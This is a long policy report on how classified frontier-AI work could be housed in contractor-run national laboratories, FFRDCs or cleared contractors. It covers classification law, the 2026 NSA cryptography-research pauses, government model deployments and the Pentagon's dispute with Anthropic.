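# Contractors, Federal Research Centers and National Laboratories as Homes for Classified AI Work

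## Three ways the United States runs secret research, and why they are proposed for AI

The United States government runs much of its secret research through organizations whose staff are not civil servants. Universities, nonprofit corporations and companies design its nuclear weapons, build its reconnaissance aircraft and advise its armed forces, under contracts that require them to protect classified information. Three arrangements cover most of this work: the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and the cleared contractor, a company the government has approved to hold secrets and employ cleared staff.

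Since 2024, several writers have proposed arrangements of this kind for frontier AI, the most capable general models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which this report calls developers, now train these models commercially. A developer's most sensitive possession is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

### The three models

At a GOCO laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, and a private or university operator employs the staff. Los Alamos, which the government founded to develop the atomic bomb, works this way. The Department of Energy hires the operator under a management and operating (M&O) contract, repays the costs that the contract rules allow, and usually adds a fee. The taxpayer therefore pays for a failed experiment, while the operator mainly risks its fee and its next contract. The department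 can order work to stop, and it can replace the operator while the laboratory keeps running. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) records that the University of California ran Los Alamos until 2006, a company called Los Alamos National Security ran it until 2018, and another company, Triad National Security, has run it since. In 2017, a Honeywell subsidiary replaced a Lockheed Martin subsidiary as the operator of Sandia, another weapons laboratory.

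A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is defined by its long-term relationship with a government sponsor. Federal rules reserve the status for research needs that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centers under 12 agencies, including 16 under the Energy Department and 10 under the Defense Department. Because a center's operator employs the staff, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. The federal government supplied $31.3 billion of the $31.8 billion that the centers spent on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. A center may see government and supplier data that ordinary contractors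 do not, but may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The sponsor directs the work and reviews the center before each renewal, which can run for up to five years. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

A cleared contractor owns its buildings, hires its own people and answers to its shareholders. The best-known example is Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that built the U-2 spy plane. Shareholders bear any loss on a fixed-price contract, while the government bears most of it if the contract reimburses costs. The agency can cancel a contract, and the company can turn down the next one, though it is less free to refuse as it comes to depend on one buyer. Lockheed gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*.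 Sankar (2025), the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told a Senate committee that the Pentagon is in effect the defense industry's only customer and shapes its suppliers through detailed requirements and five-year plans. The Pentagon also has few suppliers to choose from. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), dozens of defense firms shrank to five large ones in the decades after 1993, when William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned executives to plan for permanently lower budgets.

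A developer with a large commercial business can more easily refuse, though refusal has consequences. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to lift the company's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for its Pentagon work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours, as Dubach recounts, the defense secretary labeled the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

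These categories overlap, and official descriptions often merge them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) called the centers government-owned; the 2026 edition by Gallo calls them dependent on federal support, which is more accurate. "GOCO" describes who owns the site, while "FFRDC" describes a legal relationship with a sponsor, and the criteria the government adopted in 1967 allowed a center's facilities to be either federally owned or only federally funded. Los Alamos, Sandia and most other Energy Department laboratories are both GOCOs and FFRDCs. RAND, which runs four FFRDCs, and MITRE, which runs six, are nonprofit corporations that work from sites the government does not own. The third category also overlaps with the other two. The ban on competing applies to the center but not to its parent, so a defense company can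 run a government laboratory through one subsidiary and sell aircraft through another.

### Why AI, and who proposes what

The proposals respond to worries that a foreign state will steal the weights and that the models are turning into weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised both in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a private company probably could not protect the weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its first priority. Protecting them, he wrote, would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, guarded data centers and work inside a SCIF, a room or building approved for handling intelligence secrets. He also argued that a system more capable than any human would be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and that no democracy would leave control of it to a company's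 chief executive.

Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement closer to contracting than to a government laboratory. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, developers and the government, with the developers merging more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location by 2027 or 2028, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. Commercial use would come later, as it did for Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He conceded in a footnote that his plan would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since private companies make parts of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nevertheless reads the plan as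 the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Both descriptions fit, because shareholders could still own a company whose important decisions the state had taken over.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, went further into the practical design. They run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. They concluded that the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American developers. Much of their evidence is anonymous, including insiders' accounts of foreign states regularly stealing model weights, and outsiders cannot check it. The public cases they list involve phishing, trade secrets taken by a Google engineer, and a stolen Microsoft cryptographic key. The developers are clearly exposed, but none of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's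 weights.

Harris and Harris would prefer the Energy Department to own the project because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security, though they suggest in a footnote that a consortium of FFRDCs could oversee it. But most of the specialists they interviewed, some of them government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the models and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for new capabilities and would earn returns from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. They propose this split because of the sums involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure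 in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought a single national project unlikely. In a 2024 analysis, they predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually takes control through reporting duties, security rules, limits on customers, staff vetting and perhaps shareholdings. It would take outright ownership only as a last resort. They reasoned that the government wants control over particular uses of AI, chiefly those affecting national security, and can get it without buying companies worth trillions of dollars.

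Events up to mid-2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that rejected licensing for new models and set up a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. It also describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. The article predicts that developers will remain private but operate increasingly like the defense industry, with clearances, classified interfaces and government priority in a crisis. It also gives the military argument some support, citing reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

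### The case for leaving development private

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI but rejects his conclusion. It points out that the government never took over the industries that supply electricity and jet engines, though both are essential to a bomber. Instead, the government guards the last few steps of production and buys the rest on an open market. If a general model is a similar input, the military can keep its own data, tools and applications secret and leave the model to commercial companies. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees nearly their whole supply chain.

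A reply published with the essay objects that the software that turns a general model into a working tool has so far taken little effort to build. The writer's start-up did it with a few engineers in a few months. If a rival can copy that software so easily, guarding it protects little, and the weights are again the thing to protect. The dispute is over how much of a model's military value is already in its weights, and a model that can find software vulnerabilities with few added tools supports the view that the weights need protecting.

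Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop advanced AI within a regulatory framework set by the host government. Investors around the world could buy shares, which would be legally protected against expropriation. The hope is that long-established property rights will hold up better than a hastily created institution, and that foreign powers which own part of the venture will have less reason to race against it. The host government could still vet technical staff and require measures against espionage. The model fits badly with classified work, because a company must reduce or isolate foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before the government will clear it, and Bostrom would let a single foreign country hold perhaps 20 percent of the shares.

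*Situational Awareness* presents the national project as a prediction. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such predictions help create the dangerous world they describe, because they lead officials to see AI primarily as a matter of national defense. Even if that is true, it is still useful to know how likely the project is.

### What eleven forecasters expected

The most systematic estimate comes from a three-hour online workshop reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy took part. The specialists had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. The organizers followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each participant made a private estimate, read the others'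 pseudonymous estimates and reasons, looked at historical data, joined a moderated discussion and then gave a final estimate, without having to reach a consensus.

The question was about the first AI system able to speed up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold, assuming someone develops it in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquired a copy of the finished model that it could deploy as it saw fit. A project would not count if the White House could halt a training run but the government did not acquire the model, or if a law made companies hand over a copy of a model they had developed on their own.

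On average the participants gave such a project a 34 percent chance. The policy specialists said 40 percent and the forecasters 28. They divided the total among five forms:

| Form of project | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more organizations, public or private, in one project | 14% |
| Single contractor | One private developer signs a contract willingly and does all the work | 9% |
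| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private developer begins the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private developer to do the work | 3% |

These forms only partly match the three models. The workshop counted Lawrence Livermore, a GOCO laboratory, as a government laboratory, so a project housed entirely at such a site falls within the 4 percent. A center like MITRE's would presumably count as a private contractor. The consortium could include all three kinds of host, and participants gave its breadth as one reason for rating it highest. Four of them also thought the government would avoid favoring one developer over the others. Four said that government laboratories had fallen far behind in computing power and above all in talent. That is an argument against starting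 from scratch at a national laboratory, but a weaker one against bringing a developer's own staff there.

Historical data suggested a higher figure. The organizers had sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and calculated how often a government-led project produced them: 78 percent for very large projects, 63 percent for ambitious scientific technologies, 57 percent for technologies with both civil and military uses, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies and 23 percent for past advances in AI. Weighting the classes equally gives 59 percent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing these figures, but the group's final estimate was still far below 59 percent. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. The historical estimate depends heavily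 on the class chosen for comparison, and past advances in AI, the class closest to the subject, has the lowest figure.

The participants' average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion hardly changed their estimates. Because the 34 percent comes from eleven people and the event has no close precedent, it is best read as "quite possible, and less likely than not". It also excludes most arrangements between a private company and a state project. A developer that trained its models inside a classified facility but still decided when to begin a training run would not count as government-led, and neither would anything in the June 2026 order.

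For a developer, the odds matter less than the terms of the move. It would need to know whether it could still pay researchers what its competitors pay once the government decides which costs to reimburse, and whether its shares would still be worth holding for employees and investors if the state owns the site and perhaps the results. It would also need to know whether its own managers could still choose the research and refuse a use they object to, and whether the work could stay fast. Harris and Harris considered the government's clearance process too slow to be practical for a project like theirs, and preferred private background checks. Any of the three models can do well on all four points if its security is relaxed, so only arrangements that also meet the classified standard should be compared.

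## Decide what is to be secret, and under which law

An official needs a legal ground to classify a private discovery, and the danger of misuse is not enough by itself. The ground usually depends on whether the government paid for, owns or controls the work. If a developer using its own money and staff finds that one of its models can break a widely used cipher, it may keep the result confidential, but the result remains unclassified and researchers don't need a clearance to read it. Anyone planning to put AI work under classified security has to establish the legal ground first, because it determines which employees, buildings and computers the later rules will cover.

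### Classification by executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to classify something for the first time. Only government officials can hold it, so a developer cannot classify its own work.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
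3. The information concerns one of eight subjects. They include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, and related scientific or technological matters.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

A code-breaking result from a frontier model would easily meet the conditions on subject and damage, but if the developer found it independently, it would not meet the condition on ownership and control. The order repeats that condition in its definition of "information", so the condition also applies to the order's other provisions. For example, a contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer with a Pentagon contract is a contractor, but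 this rule does not cover its separate commercial research, because the contract does not make that research government information.

The order does not define "control", so its meaning is uncertain. If a developer lets an agency decide who may see a finding, government lawyers could argue that the finding is now under government control. The developer could reply that it is cooperating by choice and can stop. Either way, the agency can classify its own analysis of whatever the developer reports.

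The order also bars officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security", and requires them to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. These limits give a company little basis for a lawsuit, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

A contract is therefore the usual way to create secrecy. Once an agency pays for research, the results are produced for the government, and the agency can issue a classification guide that lists which elements are secret, at what level and for how long. The default period is ten years, but an official can set a period of up to 25 years. For a developer, signing a contract before the research begins settles the status of the results. To classify results that already exist, the government would first have to acquire them.

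Classified data can have the same effect as a contract. Anyone who restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry over its markings. A model trained on classified documents may be able to reproduce them, so its weights would probably be classified too. A developer that wants to keep selling the model should train only a separate copy on classified material.

### Nuclear data, patents and exports

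Nuclear information is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" means all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), does not mention who produced the data, so people often call such information "born secret". Energy Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allowed the department to classify nuclear data that private persons had generated without a government contract. The secretary or deputy secretary had to make each decision personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice of it.

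The courts have hardly tested this power against private speech. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on the question. Under the act, a model's answer about warhead design could be Restricted Data even if nobody involved has ever worked for the government. It is unsettled whether the weights that produced the answer would also count.

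The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the government believes that disclosing the invention would be "detrimental to national security", the patent office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the order ends (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Most orders cover inventions developed with government support. But 39 of the 132 new orders in fiscal 2017 were "John Doe" orders on private inventors, and officials renew most orders year after year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The Federation of American Scientists (2007) called the John Doe orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to restrict private speech, and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

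The government has been using this power more. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 the year before, and a total of 6,471 in effect. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sponsored two of the new orders and none in the previous four years. The act is still poorly suited to keeping AI work secret, because a developer can avoid it by not filing for a patent, and developers generally protect weights and training methods as trade secrets.

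Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including some foreign employees inside the United States. They can bar a Chinese engineer from reading a file, but they don't require an American employee to have a clearance to read it.

### The cryptography pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the NSA that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies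 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

By then the NSA had asked for a pause in AI-powered cryptography research. Reuters reported on December 6 that all three companies had complied (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the *New York Times* had reported that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team coordinating closely with it.

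The two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters described three proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI.
- Developers would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

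Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The largest gap is the legal basis. Executive Order 13526 does not cover a developer's independent findings, the Atomic Energy Act does not cover ciphers, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only where there is a patent application. The NSA could offer each developer a contract, which would make later findings government information and justify the clearances. It could also rely on voluntary agreements, or Congress could pass a new law.

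The June 2026 executive order that rejected licensing for new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not fill the gap. It provides for a classified process to measure AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer's unclassified model can thus receive a classified assessment, but the section that gives the director this role does not mention research findings.

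Even so, officials may already be exercising more power than the order describes. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He approved of this but compared it to a secret regulatory regime. Companies that depend on federal goodwill may feel they must comply even with a request. VandeHei named no models and cited no legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had a real choice.

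OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he also doubted the NSA could be trusted with the findings, because outsiders never know whether its code-breakers or its defenders are making the decisions. An agency that learns of a weakness first can help to fix it or exploit it.

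The sources also described problems inside the companies. One said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then lose access to it. Companies with foreign researchers would have to seek exemptions or restrict important projects to Americans. The joint statement also argued against delay, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for a mathematical result that requires no rare material or secret data.

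Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a good deal secret without classification. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They can do this quickly and without excluding foreign staff. But this protection is weaker than classification, because it depends on the companies' own vetting and security, and a company can reverse its decision.

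### The earlier dispute over university cryptography

The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography, a field the agency had dominated. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The following year an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing such research might violate arms-export rules. Hellman and others presented their work anyway.

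In the spring of 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by a group led by Carl Nicolai in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, Davida with his university's support, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

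The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an agreement with the universities. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that researchers submit cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the arrangement, which never became a legal requirement. Open research kept growing, and in the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

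Voluntary control has better prospects in 2026 than in the 1970s in one respect, because the NSA now has to persuade a few companies that already keep much of their research secret and want good relations with Washington, rather than scattered academics whose careers depended on publishing. The case for delay is also stronger, since the 2026 findings concern weaknesses in cryptography that people still use, while the disputed papers of the 1970s were largely about making new ciphers. But foreign developers are much closer behind than foreign cryptographers were then, so a pause may gain less time.

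### Choose how much to cover

A planner can draw the boundary of secrecy in four main places. The staff numbers below are rough estimates for a large developer.

| What is secret | Staff affected | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | Thousands | Published research, and whatever former employees remember |
| One subject, such as cryptography, cyberattack or weapons | Dozens | The general model, which others can use to repeat the finding |
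| Training runs and weights | Hundreds | Research ideas, and whatever customers can learn from the model's answers |
| Only the copies supplied to government | Dozens or fewer | The developer's own copy of the weights, and all its research |

Extending secrecy to the whole company protects the most, including the research ideas that would help a rival train a similar model. It would also restrict salespeople, lawyers and foreign staff who have no access to anything dangerous. The government would have to own, control or pay for nearly all of the company's work, which comes close to nationalization. Ordinary commercial sales would then need official permission.

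Limiting secrecy to one subject does the least damage to the business. The NSA's request for a small cryptography team takes this approach, and a contract with that team would provide the legal basis for secrecy. But Anthropic and OpenAI made their findings while testing general models, so an uncleared employee or a customer with the same model might make them again. This is why the NSA also wants limits on customers. Nuclear weapons data may already be secret by law, but cyberattack research is harder to keep secret because someone has to tell the software's makers about a flaw before they can fix it.

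If the main fear is that a foreign state will steal the model, the boundary should enclose the weights. It would cover the people who run the training and the engineers with access to the finished files, a group similar in size to the few hundred researchers whom Aschenbrenner expected to move to a secure site. When the model goes on sale, customers do not receive the weights, but the computers that answer their questions need a copy, so the developer would have to serve the public from facilities approved for classified work. An official could instead end classification at the commercial release, but the weights would then lose their protection while they were still worth stealing.

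Classifying only the government's copies avoids that difficulty and barely affects private pay, shares and management. It protects the government's data and its uses of the model, but does nothing to prevent theft of the same weights from the developer.

Most developers could reasonably start with strict company security around the weights and a contract for one sensitive subject. If an uncleared researcher comes across a secret result while using an ordinary model, the contract should name the person to notify, say whether the researcher may keep working on the problem, and set a deadline for the agency's decision. The 30 days that Executive Order 13526 allows for contractors' discoveries would be a sensible maximum.

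## The smallest step: supply finished models to classified networks

A developer can give the government a copy of a finished model to run on a classified network and keep training new models outside it. Only that copy, and the people who use or maintain it, fall under the classified rules. Several developers have worked this way since 2024 without changing who employs their staff, how they pay them or who owns the company. Anyone planning a larger move should first check whether this step would be enough.

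### The deals of 2024 and 2025

Developers and their partners announced the main deals within about 14 months:

| Date | Supplier | What the government got |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Permission for defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models |
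| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS | Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software, on a network approved for secret information |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker | OpenAI models to improve Anduril's defenses against drones |
| January 28, 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud |
| January 30, 2025 | OpenAI | Reasoning models for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos |
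| June 5, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for national security users |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI for Government, a program for its federal customers that began with a Pentagon agreement |
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Prototype AI tools for the Pentagon, with a ceiling of $200 million for each developer |

In several of these deals, another company connected the developer to the government. Microsoft and Amazon already ran clouds for classified data, and Palantir already sold software to military and intelligence analysts, so a developer could reach a classified network without building one. Meta did not need an intermediary for Llama because it publishes the model's weights, which an agency can install wherever it likes. Publication also means that a foreign state has no reason to steal them.

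The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards of July 2025 together. They are prototype "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that, as The Decoder notes, fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI specified a fixed amount. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the price does not depend on the developer's payroll, so government accountants have little reason to question what the developer pays its researchers.

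The $200 million is the most each developer could receive. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies must compete for individual orders. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

The agreements cover services as well as software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four developers agreed to brief officials on their models' performance, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. The Pentagon could brief them in return on military missions and threats. Google was to explain, partly in classified settings, how adversaries use AI. Even a developer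 that sells only finished models therefore needs some cleared staff.

The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

### How a model reaches a classified network

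The clearest public account of the process comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin set it out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government did not dispute the main steps:

1. Anthropic trains a model on its own systems and gives a copy to the Pentagon or to one of the Pentagon's main contractors.
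2. The cloud company and the Pentagon test the copy's security. They also give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. Once the Pentagon approves the copy, its staff can use it. Anthropic cannot see their prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
4. To improve the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the testing starts again.

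The government's copy of the model does not change after delivery, and prompts stay on government systems. An analyst can therefore enter secret documents without any of them reaching Anthropic or being used to train its next model.

To support classified projects itself, Anthropic also needed a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company, its owners and its leaders may be trusted with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted one at the top-secret level after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, officials approved Claude under two cloud security standards, FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These standards cover only unclassified information, some of it sensitive, so meeting them does not show that a supplier can handle classified information.

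Few of the developer's employees have to work on the classified side, though those who do may work away from the company's offices. The Intercept reports that a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The researchers who train the next model stay where they are and need no clearance.

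Users on government networks may get much less out of a model than commercial customers do. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who uses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. Classified networks are likely to have the same limits, because each new connection needs approval.

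### OpenAI's models on Venado

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos is an example of this arrangement at a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another "o-series" model on Venado (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

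Seven months later the models were running there, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the three laboratories for the Energy Department. Researchers were to use Venado to study problems such as how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. In its first year the machine had supported research on materials, disease and the power grid, but it would now serve only national security. Los Alamos planned another AI machine in 2026 for basic science.

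OpenAI supplied the model, and the laboratory runs it on the government's computer. OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether it could veto a use, and neither side gave a price in its announcement.

The weapons laboratory can protect only its own copy of the weights, because OpenAI still has the original. The laboratory also could not easily take over the work of training leading models. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, enough to run a model for three laboratories, but developers train their leading models on clusters many times larger.

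### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic always set conditions on the use of Claude Gov. By January 2026, it allowed defense users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

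In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

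Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

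Anthropic refused on February 26, and the president's ban and Hegseth's label followed the next day. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. His department made the label formal on March 3. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

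The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Lin considered a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage military systems through its products. She suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a chance to respond first, and had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

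On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case involving a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the contract allowed. The ruling covers Claude's use in the Pentagon's information systems, whether by the department or its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

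On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems.

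In practice, the Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other developers' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin cited April news reports that the NSA and NASA were starting to use its Mythos model.

### What the other developers signed

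OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed follow-up agreements to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits using the models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

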